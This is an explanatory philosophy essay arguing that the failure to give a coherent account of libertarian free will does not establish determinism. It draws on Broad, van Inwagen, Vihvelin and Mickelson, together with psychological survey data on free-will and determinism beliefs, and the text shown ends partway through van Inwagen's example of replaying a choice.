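# Why rejecting a conception of free will does not establish determinism

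## What do free will, determinism and indeterminism mean?

Free will is, roughly, a significant kind of control that people have, or seem to have, over their own actions. Western philosophers have discussed it since Plato and Aristotle (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Free Will*, 2002), and they still disagree about what it is and whether anyone has it. Much of this disagreement is about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. Libertarians (unrelated to the political view) hold that people have free will and that it requires some choices that nothing fixes in advance. Their critics often reply that nobody has explained how a choice can be both undetermined and under the chooser's control.

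Some people draw a much larger conclusion from that criticism. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. No one has given a coherent account of libertarian free will.
2. So libertarian free will does not exist.
3. So there is no free will.
4. So determinism is true.

Each "so" marks a separate inference and needs its own test, since one may hold where another fails. The first three steps concern people and their choices, while the fourth concerns the whole universe, including the parts without people.

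### Determinism and its denial

*Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), by C. D. Broad, explains determinism with the example of two billiard balls colliding on a table. Suppose someone knows the general laws of motion and elastic impact, the balls' masses and elasticity, their directions and speeds when they meet, and that the table is smooth and level. The balls' directions and speeds just after the collision follow logically from this information, so anyone who accepted it all and denied the result would be contradicting himself. Broad calls an event completely determined when true propositions of these kinds entail that it happens precisely as it does. Determinism is the doctrine that every event is completely determined.

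Entailment is a relation between propositions, and whether it holds does not depend on anyone noticing it. Broad therefore insists that his definition has nothing to do with the limits of human knowledge. Propositions that entail an event may exist even if nobody knows them, and everybody may believe in such propositions when there are none.

Contemporary philosophers usually define determinism for the whole world at once. On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. Only the forward direction matters for the debate about human action. If S(t) is the complete description of the world at time t, and L is the complete statement of the laws, determinism is the claim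 that

for every time t and every later time u, S(t) and L together entail S(u).

The description has to cover the whole world because anything outside it might interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who looks up on a clear night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light that caught her eye had not yet reached the solar system, so a perfect description of the solar system at that date, even with all the laws added, would not have entailed her decision. The same entry explains why determinism has seemed threatening. When Ted goes to the fridge for a beer, his thirst and the football on television look like his reasons for going. It is very different if the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that he goes.

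In his part of Broad, Eddington and Braithwaite's *Indeterminacy and Indeterminism*, Broad defines indeterminism as simply the denial of determinism. Because determinism is a claim about all events, it is false if even one thing, at one moment, could have been in a different state although everything else in the world up to then had been just as it was. The exception may be partial. In Broad's example, a flash of light has a completely determined shade and saturation but not a completely determined intensity, which would be enough to make determinism false.

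An event that makes determinism false need not involve a human being. Broad points out that all voluntary decisions might be completely determined while the behavior of electrons is not. He calls the claim that some decisions could have gone otherwise, given exactly the same previous history of the world, volitional indeterminism. Volitional indeterminism implies indeterminism, but not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism gives the extreme case of a world where a particle appears spontaneously once every thousand years in a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but hardly anyone would feel freer because of the particle.

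A world can fail to be deterministic in two ways. Its laws may be probabilistic, giving an event a chance of less than one instead of requiring it. Or some events may fall under no law at all. Reaching step 4 requires ruling out both possibilities for every event.

### Claims that pass for determinism

In ordinary discussion, people often confuse determinism with one of four other claims, each of which can make step 4 look easier than it is. The most common is that every event has a cause. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Causality and Determination* (1971) that this claim is not equivalent to determinism, using an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter and places the counter near radioactive material, so that the bomb will go off if the counter registers a certain reading. Nothing determines beforehand whether it will, but if the bomb does go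 off, we can still be sure what caused the explosion.

Anscombe's other example is a person who catches a disease after a single contact with someone who has it. The contact was the cause, although it may not have made the illness inevitable. This case is less decisive than the bomb. Steward (2022) points out in *What does causality have to do with necessity?* that an opponent can enlarge the cause to include the length of the contact, the patient's age and the lack of a vaccination, and then maintain that all of this together did make the illness inevitable. Anscombe answers that nobody has shown that such a complete set of conditions always exists. The bomb avoids the objection if the radioactive emission really is random, because then there is nothing left to add to the cause. According to Steward, most recent theories of causation are probabilistic. So everything could have a cause without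 being determined, and finding uncaused choices absurd is not yet a reason to believe in determinism.

Determinism is different from predictability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could see the whole future as clearly as the past, but determinism does not require that anything could do this calculation. In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones, so a finite observer may be unable to forecast a system's behavior even if its laws are deterministic. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. Anscombe mentions the luminous dial of a watch. The tiny flashes that make it glow follow only a statistical law, but there are so many of them that the owner can count on being able to read the time. Similarly, reliable forecasts of what people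 will do would not prove that their decisions are determined.

Determinism does not support fatalism, which in one common sense is the view that the future will be the same whatever we do. According to the ancient "idle argument" for fatalism, there is no point in a sick man calling a doctor, because if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls, and if he is fated not to recover, the doctor will not help. But in a deterministic world the man may well recover because the doctor came. The past and the laws of nature then entail his recovery by entailing the call and the treatment that bring it about.

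The word "fatalism" has other uses. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, notes that people sometimes use it for determinism combined with the denial of human freedom. Philosophers more often use it for the view that we are powerless to do anything except what we actually do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* explains. The classic argument for that view comes from Aristotle's discussion of a sea battle. Suppose that in 1900 one person predicts a sea battle on 1 January 2100 and another denies that there will be one. According to the argument, one of them is already right, so either the battle or its absence is already unavoidable. Most philosophers think the step from "true" to "unavoidable" is a mistake. Even if the argument were sound, it would not support determinism, because it does not mention causes or laws and would apply just as well in a world full of chance. The Blog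 of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) likewise distinguishes fatalism from determinism on the ground that fatalism makes no reference to causation.

The claim that human behavior falls under natural law is weaker than determinism, though many people accept it on scientific grounds and equate the two. Determinism requires laws that cover everything, so it implies that human behavior falls under natural law. The reverse does not hold, because laws can be probabilistic. Suppose a law gives anyone in a certain state of mind and brain a 70 percent chance of accepting a job offer. A decision to accept would fall under the law, and a psychologist could cite the law in explaining it, but the law and the earlier state would not entail it. Anscombe compares the laws of nature with the rules of chess, which nobody breaks but which seldom dictate the next move.

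*Laws Loosened* notes that libertarians are sometimes said to have to treat people as exempt from the laws of nature. Libertarians who believe that humans, unlike anything else in nature, have the power to start new chains of events do seem to need a partly lawless world. Others require only that some choices have causes that do not make them inevitable.

### The main positions

Determinism is a claim about the world and its laws, while free will concerns what people can do, so connecting them takes a further claim. Incompatibilism is the view that there is no free will if determinism is true. Compatibilism is the view that free will could exist in a deterministic world. Neither view implies that our world is deterministic or that it isn't. Many compatibilists are agnostic about determinism, though people often picture them as determinists who would like to keep free will. An incompatibilist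 can be agnostic too.

Libertarianism combines incompatibilism with the claim that we have free will, which together imply that determinism is false. Hard determinists are also incompatibilists, but they believe that determinism is true and conclude that we lack free will. The older literature recognized only these two kinds of incompatibilist, which may partly explain why people who give up on libertarianism suppose that they have to become hard determinists. There are other ways to deny free will. Impossibilists, for example, believe that beings like us could not have it whether or not determinism is true.

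Libertarian free will requires some of our choices to be undetermined and yet under our control. In his lecture, Broad treats these as a negative and a positive condition. The negative condition is that the laws, the agent's character and the circumstances leave more than one choice open. Broad thought this condition was perfectly intelligible and might sometimes be fulfilled, but he objected to the positive one. He argued that if a choice is open and nothing more, the fact that a person did one thing and not the other is "in the strictest sense, an accident", for which nobody deserves praise or blame. He came to believe that nothing could be added to openness to solve this problem. The complaint in step 1 is normally about this positive condition, so someone who thinks it is unanswerable can still find nothing wrong with the idea of an undetermined event.

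In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen reports a large 2009 online survey of philosophers. About 59 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 14 percent libertarianism, and 12 percent the view that there is no free will. Van Inwagen, himself an incompatibilist, warns against relying on these figures because by then philosophers no longer used the terms consistently. Many who called themselves compatibilists meant that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism, which is a different claim.

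### Free will and conceptions of it

Free will is a kind of control over one's actions, and a conception of free will is an account of what that control consists of. One can reject an account of something without rejecting the thing itself. Physicists, for example, gave up the theory that heat is a weightless fluid without concluding that nothing is hot. Rejecting an account of free will might mean rejecting free will itself if the account covered everything the term could reasonably mean, but someone would have to argue that it did.

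On one widespread conception, having free will means being able, at least sometimes, to do something other than what one does. Van Inwagen illustrates this with Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who is going to stay in her cell. He reasons that if she is able to escape, she must be able to bring about a future that does not fit the actual past and the actual laws, and that she plainly has no such power. On the more modest account of classical compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to, and determinism does not rule that out. Broad objected that even a man in the last stages of morphine addiction would have abstained if he had willed it strongly enough. But he may be unable to will it that strongly, and we hesitate to say that he ought to have resisted.

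Other philosophers define free will as whatever control a person must have to be morally responsible. This definition leaves open whether that control includes the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt's work has persuaded some philosophers that it does not, so they can deny that people have this ability and still hold that people are morally responsible.

A third conception defines free will as being the source of one's acts. It also has a demanding and a less demanding form. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that the person, not the person's motives, must cause a free choice. The classical compatibilists required only that the act come from the agent's own strongest desires.

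Van Inwagen has come to think that philosophers should stop using the phrase "free will". In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), he argues that it no longer has a single meaning, and he calls "libertarian free will" and "compatibilist free will" horrible, confused phrases. He would rather ask whether anyone in a deterministic world is able to do either of two things. His objection is fair against people who talk as if there were two substances, one of which we might have and the other not. "Libertarian free will" is less misleading when "libertarian" only marks a requirement that only some philosophers place on free will.

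Even so, the meaning of "free will" could shift between steps 2 and 3. If the phrase in step 3 is short for "libertarian free will", step 3 only repeats step 2. If it means whatever control could make people responsible for what they do, step 3 is a much stronger claim and needs the further premise that only undetermined choices could give people that control.

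## If there is no free will, must determinism be true?

The last step of the argument runs from "there is no free will" (step 3) to "determinism is true" (step 4). One can test this step without deciding whether the earlier ones work. Even if step 3 is true in the strongest sense, and nobody has free will of any kind, determinism does not follow.

### The inference in reverse

Let D stand for "determinism is true" and F for "someone has free will". The step relies on the conditional

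if not F, then D.

A conditional is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, which results from swapping its two halves and denying both. "If it is a whale, it is a mammal" has the contrapositive "if it is not a mammal, it is not a whale", and nobody can consistently accept one and reject the other. The contrapositive of the conditional above is

if not D, then F.

If the absence of free will implied determinism, then indeterminism would imply free will. In that case, if physicists established that a single electron had once moved at random, it would follow that someone has free will.

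Both conditionals fail in a world that contains only one radioactive atom. The laws give the atom a fifty percent chance of decaying in any given year, and nothing about its earlier state settles when it will decay. Suppose it decays after nine years. It could have had exactly the same history up to that moment and not decayed then, so determinism is false in this world. There is also no free will, because there is nobody to have it. Kadri Vihvelin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on arguments for incompatibilism, requires only that one humanlike creature act freely on one occasion for free will to exist, and this world has no such creature.

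An argument is valid only if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. In the one-atom world, "there is no free will" is true and "determinism is true" is false, so the step from 3 to 4 is invalid.

The inference still fails if we add people to the example. If the world with the atom also contained a hundred people, all in a coma from birth to death, nobody would say the atom gave them free will. In *Quantum mechanics and free will*, the astrophysicist López-Corredoira gives the example of a robot built to follow random laws. Its movements are undetermined, but he thinks it is obviously not free.

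### The fallacy

Someone who moves from step 3 to step 4 usually has incompatibilism in mind, which is the conditional "if D, then not F". Inferring D from this conditional and "not F" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if Ana is in Tokyo, she is not in Paris, but her not being in Paris doesn't show that she is in Tokyo, since she may be in Lima.

The word "incompatible" makes the mistake easier. Two claims are incompatible if they cannot both be true, but both may still be false. For example, "Ana is in Tokyo" and "Ana is in Paris" are both false if she is in Rome. Exactly one of determinism and indeterminism, however, must be true. People who use "free will" loosely to mean indeterminism may therefore think the same holds for determinism and free will. But incompatibilism implies only that they cannot both be true.

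People who argue from quantum physics to free will make the same mistake in the opposite direction. López-Corredoira writes it in symbols, with p for determinism and q for free will. They start from p → ¬q (if determinism is true, there is no free will) and suppose that it implies ¬p → q (if determinism is false, there is free will). The second formula is the contrapositive of ¬q → p, the step from 3 to 4. A physicist who derives free will from random atoms and a skeptic who derives determinism from the lack of free will therefore rely on equivalent claims.

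López-Corredoira traces the physicists' version to an old habit of treating determinism and the denial of free will as the same thing. One of his examples is the physicist Pascual Jordan, who argued in 1944 that if processes on the scale of single atoms control living things, then the theory that organisms are machines can hardly survive. Jordan counted the denial of free will among that theory's consequences. He recognized the objection that a dice cup may not be a much better model of an organism than a machine is. In 1955 he claimed only that we can no longer rule out that the will intervenes in the movements of the body's atoms. An incompatibilist can reasonably accept this later claim, since refuting determinism would remove one objection to free will. There may be other objections, and removing one does not show that anybody has free will.

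### The premise that would be needed

The step from 3 to 4 becomes valid if one adds the premise that indeterminism guarantees free will. None of the usual positions includes this premise. Libertarians think free will requires undetermined choices that the person controls, and the random motion of atoms does not produce such choices. Compatibilists think free will depends on abilities such as acting for reasons, and a world can lack creatures with those abilities whether or not its laws are deterministic. A free will skeptic could accept the premise only if they were already a determinist.

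The premise is especially hard to reconcile with the start of the argument. The usual objection to libertarians is that an undetermined choice may be a mere accident, which is a reason to deny that indeterminism guarantees free will. Someone who raises this objection at step 1 and then moves from step 3 to step 4 is relying on a claim he has already rejected.

A more modest premise would apply only to our world: everything that happens, apart from free choices, is determined. If there are no free choices, then everything is determined. This picture may account for much of the argument's appeal. Vihvelin notes that older writers on free will assumed that determinism was the working hypothesis of science. Anyone who thinks of nature as deterministic, with the human will as the one suspected exception, is left with determinism if they give up that exception.

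The premise that only free choices could be undetermined already includes nearly all of determinism. Accepting it requires evidence that the weather, the decay of atoms and the movements of animals are all determined, and the failure of libertarianism provides none. The premise also rules out undetermined choices that nobody controls. Critics of libertarianism can hardly assume that there are no such choices, since they maintain that nobody would control an undetermined choice.

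Stating the premise as "either determinism is true or there is free will" does not help. If there is no free will, that statement is true only if determinism is true. So anyone who accepts that there is no free will should have the same doubts about the premise as about determinism.

### Four combinations

Beliefs about determinism and free will can be combined in four ways. The table illustrates them with the example of Nora, who has decided to study medicine.

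| | There is free will | There is no free will |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism is true | Soft determinism: the past and the laws entailed Nora's decision, and she made it freely because she acted on her own reasons. | Hard determinism: the past and the laws entailed Nora's decision, and for that reason it was not free. |
| Determinism is false | Libertarianism: Nora's decision was free, which it could not have been if the past and the laws had entailed it. Compatibilism with indeterminism: some events are random, but Nora's decision was free because she acted on her own reasons, and it would have been free in a deterministic world too. | Skepticism with indeterminism: some events are random, perhaps including some in Nora's brain, but this gave her no control over what she decided. |

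If incompatibilism is true, free will cannot exist in a deterministic world. But to infer determinism from the absence of free will, we would also have to rule out an indeterministic world without free will, and incompatibilism gives no reason to do that.

The two views in the bottom left cell are easy to confuse because supporters of both believe that determinism is false and that people have free will. They disagree about whether free will requires determinism to be false. Suppose that physicists replaced quantum mechanics with a theory on which everything, including radioactive decay, is determined. A libertarian who accepted the new theory would have to give up either her belief in free will or her incompatibilism. A compatibilist who had believed that decay is random would give up that belief and still believe in free will.

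Vihvelin's example of a hard determinist is the eighteenth-century French philosopher Baron d'Holbach. She also counts as hard determinists people who think that determinism is only close enough to true in the ways that matter for free will, though strictly speaking they belong in the bottom row.

People deny free will for several reasons, and not all of them require determinism to be true. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, describes hard determinism as the standard ground for denying free will, but notes that more recent skeptics have argued both that determinism would rule out free will and that indeterminism would make action too much a matter of chance. A very few appeal to luck, to naturalism, or to the idea that conscious thoughts have no effect on what we do. Someone who accepts that last idea could deny free will without taking a view on determinism. She could even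 be a compatibilist, because she might think that people in a deterministic world would be free if their conscious thoughts guided their behavior.

López-Corredoira (2016) is skeptical of free will but does not rely on determinism. In *Against Free Will in the Contemporary Natural Sciences*, he considers classical physics and then quantum physics, and concludes that neither allows free will. He defines free will as an origin of choices entirely outside nature, so any law covering a choice, even a statistical one, would exclude it. He expects many modern authors to find this demanding definition old-fashioned, and compatibilists will reject it. But his position is consistent. He denies free will while being willing to accept that the laws of nature are indeterministic.

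The table covers beliefs about the actual world. Compatibilism and incompatibilism have no cells of their own because they are views about what is possible.

### When free will is impossible

Vihvelin states the positions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Determinism is contingent, meaning it is true in some possible worlds and false in others. A free will world is one in which at least one humanlike creature has free will. Incompatibilism is usually defined as the view that no deterministic world is a free will world, and compatibilism as the view that at least one is. Exactly one of these views must be true.

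She thinks that these definitions go wrong if free will is impossible. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson, argue that creatures like us could not have free will under any laws, roughly because we would have had to create ourselves. If they are right, there are no free will worlds, so no deterministic world is a free will world, and incompatibilism is true by these definitions. But determinism is not the reason we lack free will in those worlds. Similarly, if round squares are impossible, there are none on Tuesdays, but not because it is Tuesday. Incompatibilists have traditionally wanted to claim that we would lack free will in a deterministic world *because* determinism is true, and they cannot claim this if we would lack it anyway.

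Vihvelin therefore divides the positions into three:

- Impossibilism: there are no free will worlds.
- Incompatibilism: there are free will worlds, but none of them is deterministic.
- Compatibilism: there are free will worlds, and some of them are deterministic.

On her definitions, compatibilism and incompatibilism cannot both be true, but they are both false if impossibilism is true.

This matters for the argument from step 1 to step 4 because it starts from a charge of incoherence. If the idea of free will really is incoherent, there is no free will in any possible world, including all the worlds with random atoms. "There is no free will" is then true in every world, and such a claim cannot entail one that is true only in some. The absence of free will would be compatible with any laws whatever. (Whether rejecting libertarian free will could still make determinism more probable is a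 separate question.)

Incompatibilists in Vihvelin's sense believe that free will depends on what the laws are like, so if they discovered that nobody has it, they could reasonably suspect that the laws are the reason. But they think free will requires laws that are indeterministic in the right way, so the laws might instead be indeterministic in the wrong way. The lack of free will might also have nothing to do with the laws. The people in comas would lack it even under laws that any libertarian would accept.

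Michael McKenna objected in 2010 that Vihvelin's three-way division leaves out people who are both incompatibilists and impossibilists. Mickelson (2015), in *A critique of Vihvelin’s Three-fold Classification*, describes the kind of philosopher he had in mind, someone who thinks that deterministic laws destroy free will in one way and indeterministic laws destroy it in another. This philosopher believes that free will is impossible, but also that determinism is what rules it out in deterministic worlds. Vihvelin's definitions make this combination contradictory because they require incompatibilists to believe that free will is possible.

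Mickelson thinks that McKenna's example is not enough to refute Vihvelin, who argues that the combination is incoherent and could reply that it only looks coherent. Mickelson therefore challenges Vihvelin's argument, which in her view confuses two questions. The first is whether free will and deterministic laws can exist in the same world. If they cannot, Mickelson calls them incompossible. The second is whether deterministic laws undermine free will, and she uses "incompatible" only when they do. Impossibilists must deny that free will and deterministic laws can exist together, but Mickelson sees no reason why they could not also hold that such laws undermine free will.

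She gives the example of a philosopher who believes that deterministic laws undermine free will and that the laws of nature had to be deterministic. He concludes from determinism that free will is impossible, and he would also reject the one-atom world as impossible. If determinism is true in every possible world, the step from 3 to 4 is technically valid. But then determinism follows from every premise, including the premise that everyone has free will, so the absence of free will does not support it.

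Mickelson also points out that Vihvelin rejected the usual definition of incompatibilism for leaving out the word "because", yet Vihvelin's replacement leaves it out too. Free will could be possible yet never occur in a deterministic world for some reason other than determinism. This objection seems correct, and adding the explanation to the definition could meet it. That change would also stop impossibilism from implying incompatibilism, as Vihvelin wanted, without requiring incompatibilists to believe that free will is possible.

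The confusion comes partly from the history of the word "incompatibilist." According to Mickelson, the philosopher Keith Lehrer introduced it in a 1960 dissertation, and van Inwagen later made it popular. Both used it for the claim that determinism and free will cannot both be true, and the term did not include any explanation of why. Other philosophers have since used "compatibilist" and "incompatibilist" differently. Neil Levy, for example, believes that free will is impossible but calls himself a compatibilist, because he does not think deterministic laws are what threatens it. Mickelson's *On the Relations and Relata of (In)compatibilism* distinguishes four relations that philosophers commonly have in mind when they use these terms. Under any definition, if determinism and free will are incompatible, they cannot occur together, but both could still be absent.

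### Do people treat free will and determinism as opposites?

Psychologists have measured belief in free will since at least the early 1980s, and some of their questionnaires relied on the assumption behind step 4. Viney and colleagues published a scale in 1982 with instructions that defined determinism as the denial of free will. At one point, respondents had to choose between "I believe strongly in free will" and "I believe strongly in determinism". A scale that Rakos and colleagues published in 2008 also put free will and determinism at opposite ends of a single line. In *The free will inventory* (2014), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues criticize both scales for this. Respondents can express less belief in free will only by moving toward determinism, so researchers cannot tell from the answers whether people separate the two.

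Delroy Paulhus and Jasmine Carey's FAD-Plus scale, published in 2011, measures belief in free will and belief in determinism separately. Respondents rate 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which cover four subjects: free will, "scientific determinism", "fatalistic determinism" and unpredictability. Over several rounds with several hundred people, scores for free will and scientific determinism tended to be uncorrelated. Nadelhoffer and colleagues report that the participants were white college students in two of the studies and American residents of European heritage in another. In a 2009 thesis, *Development and validation of a measure of free will belief*, Carey had likewise found the two beliefs relatively independent in samples of 222 and 161 people, using an earlier version with 26 statements.

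If people generally inferred determinism from a lack of free will, and free will from indeterminism, those who scored low on one scale should have scored high on the other, and the two scores should have had a strong negative correlation. A correlation near zero means that a person's free will score is almost no help in predicting their determinism score.

The FAD-Plus scale measures something rather different from belief in determinism. *What Do You Believe In?* (Caspar, Verdin and colleagues, 2017) translates the scale into French and prints all the statements in both languages. Those for scientific determinism include "Your genes determine your future" and "Childhood environment will determine your success as an adult". A determinist can reject both, because the past that fixes someone's future includes much more than genes and childhood. Someone who believes that everything involves a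 little chance might still agree with both, taking them loosely to mean that genes and upbringing matter a great deal.

The statement closest to the philosophical subject is that human behavior, like that of other animals, always follows the laws of nature. Even this does not imply determinism, since the laws may be probabilistic. In Caspar and colleagues' first sample of 711 usable questionnaires, agreement with this statement was only weakly associated with the rest of the scientific determinism group, and almost as strongly associated with the free will group (the loadings, which measure how closely a statement belongs with a group, were 0.26 and 0.24). So these Belgian respondents do not seem to have taken the laws of nature as a denial of free will.

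Nadelhoffer and colleagues designed the Free Will Inventory to match the philosophers' concepts more closely. Its first part has five statements each on free will, determinism and dualism, here the belief that people have souls or that the mind is more than the brain. One free will statement is "People always have the ability to do otherwise", and one determinism statement is that, given how things were at the Big Bang, everything afterward could happen in only one way. After four rounds of development, the researchers tested the final version on 330 people from an online panel, who rated each statement from 1 to 7. Belief in free will and belief in determinism were not significantly correlated.

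The one exception was the African American respondents, whose belief in free will and belief in determinism were *positively* correlated, at 0.43. The group had only 33 people, too few to support much of a conclusion, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if they saw the two as alternatives.

Paulhus and Carey concluded that ordinary people see free will and determinism as quite compatible. Nadelhoffer and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion, and their caution seems right. Two beliefs can be uncorrelated because people consider them compatible, but also because people have never thought about them together. A correlation near zero could also result from mixing a group that sees the two as opposites with another that tends to agree with both. There is also little in the studies about people who deny free will, whose reasoning is in question here. While developing the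 inventory, the researchers found that so many people agreed with some statements that they had to add words like "always" and "completely" to get different answers.

The second part of the inventory has more direct questions about what free will is, and the answers do not consistently favor either side. In one round, 79 percent of respondents agreed with the libertarian statement that free will is the ability to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice were the same. On average, people agreed just as strongly with the compatibilist statement that free will is the ability to make a choice that would have been different if one's beliefs or desires had been different. Both averages were about 5.4 out of 7. People also tended to agree that we could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern human behavior. Deery, Davis and Carey, in *The Free-Will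 Intuitions Scale and the question of natural compatibilism*, likewise found that people's intuitions are not exclusively compatibilist or incompatibilist.

Belief in free will was more closely related to belief in souls and immaterial minds than to belief in determinism. In the inventory's final sample, it correlated with dualism at about 0.32. Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019), in *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, found the same pattern across cultures. For many people, giving up belief in free will may therefore have more to do with coming to see humans as physical than with whether they think the laws of physics leave room for chance.

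Respondents may also have understood determinism differently from philosophers. In two of the four rounds of development, the statements about determinism grouped with statements about fate, and in another the two formed separate groups. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale*, compared answers to the FAD-Plus in English, Chinese, Japanese and French and advised caution in interpreting scores from different languages. Among their Chinese respondents, belief in free will was hard to distinguish from the belief that one controls what happens in one's own life. So although belief in free will and belief in determinism were independent in mostly American samples, they may not be independent everywhere.

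The 2009 survey of philosophers also doesn't show how many respondents accepted determinism. Only the answer "libertarianism" implied anything about whether determinism is true. Those who denied free will could accept or reject determinism, and so could the compatibilists.

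## Does the lack of a coherent account show that libertarian free will does not exist?

Although the last step of the argument fails, the first might still succeed. It runs from "no one has given a coherent account of libertarian free will" (step 1) to "libertarian free will does not exist" (step 2). Critics of libertarianism may mean any of three things by step 1:

- Nobody has yet explained how a choice could be both undetermined and under the chooser's control.
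- Philosophers have proposed explanations, but all of them fail.
- The notion of such a choice is contradictory, so no explanation could succeed.

The charge of contradiction is the only one of these claims that entails step 2. A largest whole number, for example, cannot exist because adding one to it would give a larger whole number. But failing to explain something does not entail that it doesn't exist. In the nineteenth century, physicists tried to explain the sun's heat by chemical burning and then by slow contraction under gravity. Neither process could have kept the sun hot for as long as the geologists' evidence required. The heat came from nuclear fusion, which nobody yet knew about.

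A long failure to explain libertarian free will is still some evidence that no explanation exists, especially if people would probably have found one by now. Physicists could see the sun, so they knew that something kept it hot even before they could explain what. It is much less clear that anyone has comparable evidence of undetermined choices.

People sometimes call libertarian free will meaningless, which is a different complaint. Balaguer (2023) points out in *Libertarianism* that a concept of libertarian freedom has to exist before anyone can call it incoherent. By the same reasoning, if the phrase "libertarian free will" meant nothing, step 2 would mean nothing either.

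Broad, van Inwagen and Galen Strawson have each given a well-known argument that could fill the gap between steps 1 and 2. Broad and van Inwagen give versions of the luck objection, that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance and so is not under the agent's control.

### Broad's argument

Broad presented his argument in 1934, in the lecture he gave on becoming Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy at Cambridge. He started from moral judgments. If we tell someone that he ought not to have done something, we imply that he could have avoided it. As Broad's example of the morphine addict shows, it is not enough that he would have avoided it if he had willed to strongly enough. Nor does it help to add that his will would have been stronger if he had made better choices when he was younger, because the same question arises about those choices. Broad concluded that the judgment requires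 a "could" with no "if" attached to it, which he called categorical. His argument that nobody could have acted otherwise in the way that this kind of blame requires has roughly the following steps:

1. A person deserves praise or blame for an action only if he categorically could have acted otherwise.
2. This requires that something among the causes of the action, such as the strength of one of his desires, was not completely determined.
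3. If nothing more is true, it is an accident that he acted as he did, and nobody deserves praise or blame for an accident.
4. It does not help to add that he made an effort to strengthen one desire, because if the effort was undetermined, it was an accident too.
5. So the person himself, and not any event in him, would have to determine the effort.
6. But if anything determines an event, other events must be part of its cause.
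7. So nobody can deserve praise or blame in this sense.

Premise 2 is Broad's negative condition. It allows the desires to determine the action completely, as long as their strength is undetermined. In the rest of the argument, Broad looks for the positive condition.

The obvious candidate is effort. People say that they threw their weight behind one desire and might have thrown it behind the other. Broad agreed that they describe a real and familiar experience. But he noted that the phrases are metaphors drawn from particular efforts, such as pressing down one side of a balance, so they do not explain what effort is. They also do not resolve the original difficulty, since we can still ask why the person made this effort and not the opposite one.

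Broad suspected that believers in free will really want to say that the self determines the effort. He included this claim in his definition of libertarianism, which makes it narrower than the usual one. In premise 6, he objected to the claim by asking how anything could determine the moment an effort begins if the effort's cause included nothing that happens at a particular time. A person exists for years before and after the effort, so their existence alone cannot explain why it happened then. According to Broad, saying that a stone broke a window is short for saying that the moving stone's contact with the window caused it to break.

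Broad's argument does not assume determinism, and he did not infer it. Premise 6, which can sound deterministic, covers only events that something determines, and Broad allowed that there may be others. At the end of the lecture he called libertarianism "self-evidently impossible, whilst Indeterminism is prima facie possible" (possible on the face of it). His final conclusion was an ethical one, that it is highly probable that the categorical "ought" does not apply to anything.

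Broad also described a reply to premise 3 that he did not know how to refute. A libertarian could admit that our efforts are accidents but still say that we are responsible for accidents of this unique kind. Broad was strongly inclined to think this reply mistaken. But if he could not refute it, he had not found a contradiction in the idea of being responsible for an undetermined effort. His charge of impossibility applies only to the claim that the self determines the effort, so the charge depends on premise 6.

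### Agent causation

Some libertarians reject premise 6. They believe in agent causation, in which a person causes a decision and this does not consist in the decision being caused by events in the person. Unlike Broad's libertarians, they need not say that anything determines the decision.

Critics of agent causation ask what "Jane caused her decision to speak" adds to "Jane decided to speak". Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, gives the standard reply that all causation is puzzling. It is just as hard to say what "the earlier event caused the later one" adds to "one event followed another". He does not understand agent causation and thinks that using it to explain free will is explaining "a mystery by a mystery", but he does not treat this as proof that agent causation does not exist. The phrase "curved space" would also have sounded like nonsense if a science fiction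 writer had made it up, yet general relativity gave it a use.

Agent causation seems less strange if things in general, and not only people, can be causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, a growing number of philosophers believe this, often for reasons unrelated to free will. Some of them think that things and events cause their effects together. For example, a stone breaks a window only when a change in the stone also breaks it. This view can answer Broad's question about time, because the change happens at a particular time even though the stone does not. However, an electron may then also be an undetermined cause of what it does, even though it has no free will. Controlling one's choices must therefore involve more than being an undetermined cause.

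The luck objection also applies to agent-causal accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Leo, who causes his own decision to tell the truth but could, with exactly the same history, have caused a decision to lie. Nothing before that moment accounts for the difference, so it looks like luck. An agent-causal libertarian can answer that exercising free will consists in causing a decision, so the difference lies in how Leo exercises it. This answer contains no obvious contradiction, and a critic who alleges one has to say where it is. But the answer does not explain why causing a decision in this way amounts to controlling it.

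### Replaying a choice

Van Inwagen gives a version of the luck objection that does not rely on Broad's claim about causes. He imagines Jane deciding whether to confess a lie to John. A pulse of current in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left, she will confess, and if it goes right, she will say nothing. Neither the laws of nature nor the state of her brain settles which way it will go. Van Inwagen finds it very hard to see how the pulse's path could be up to Jane. If she did something to make it go left, its path would no longer be undetermined.

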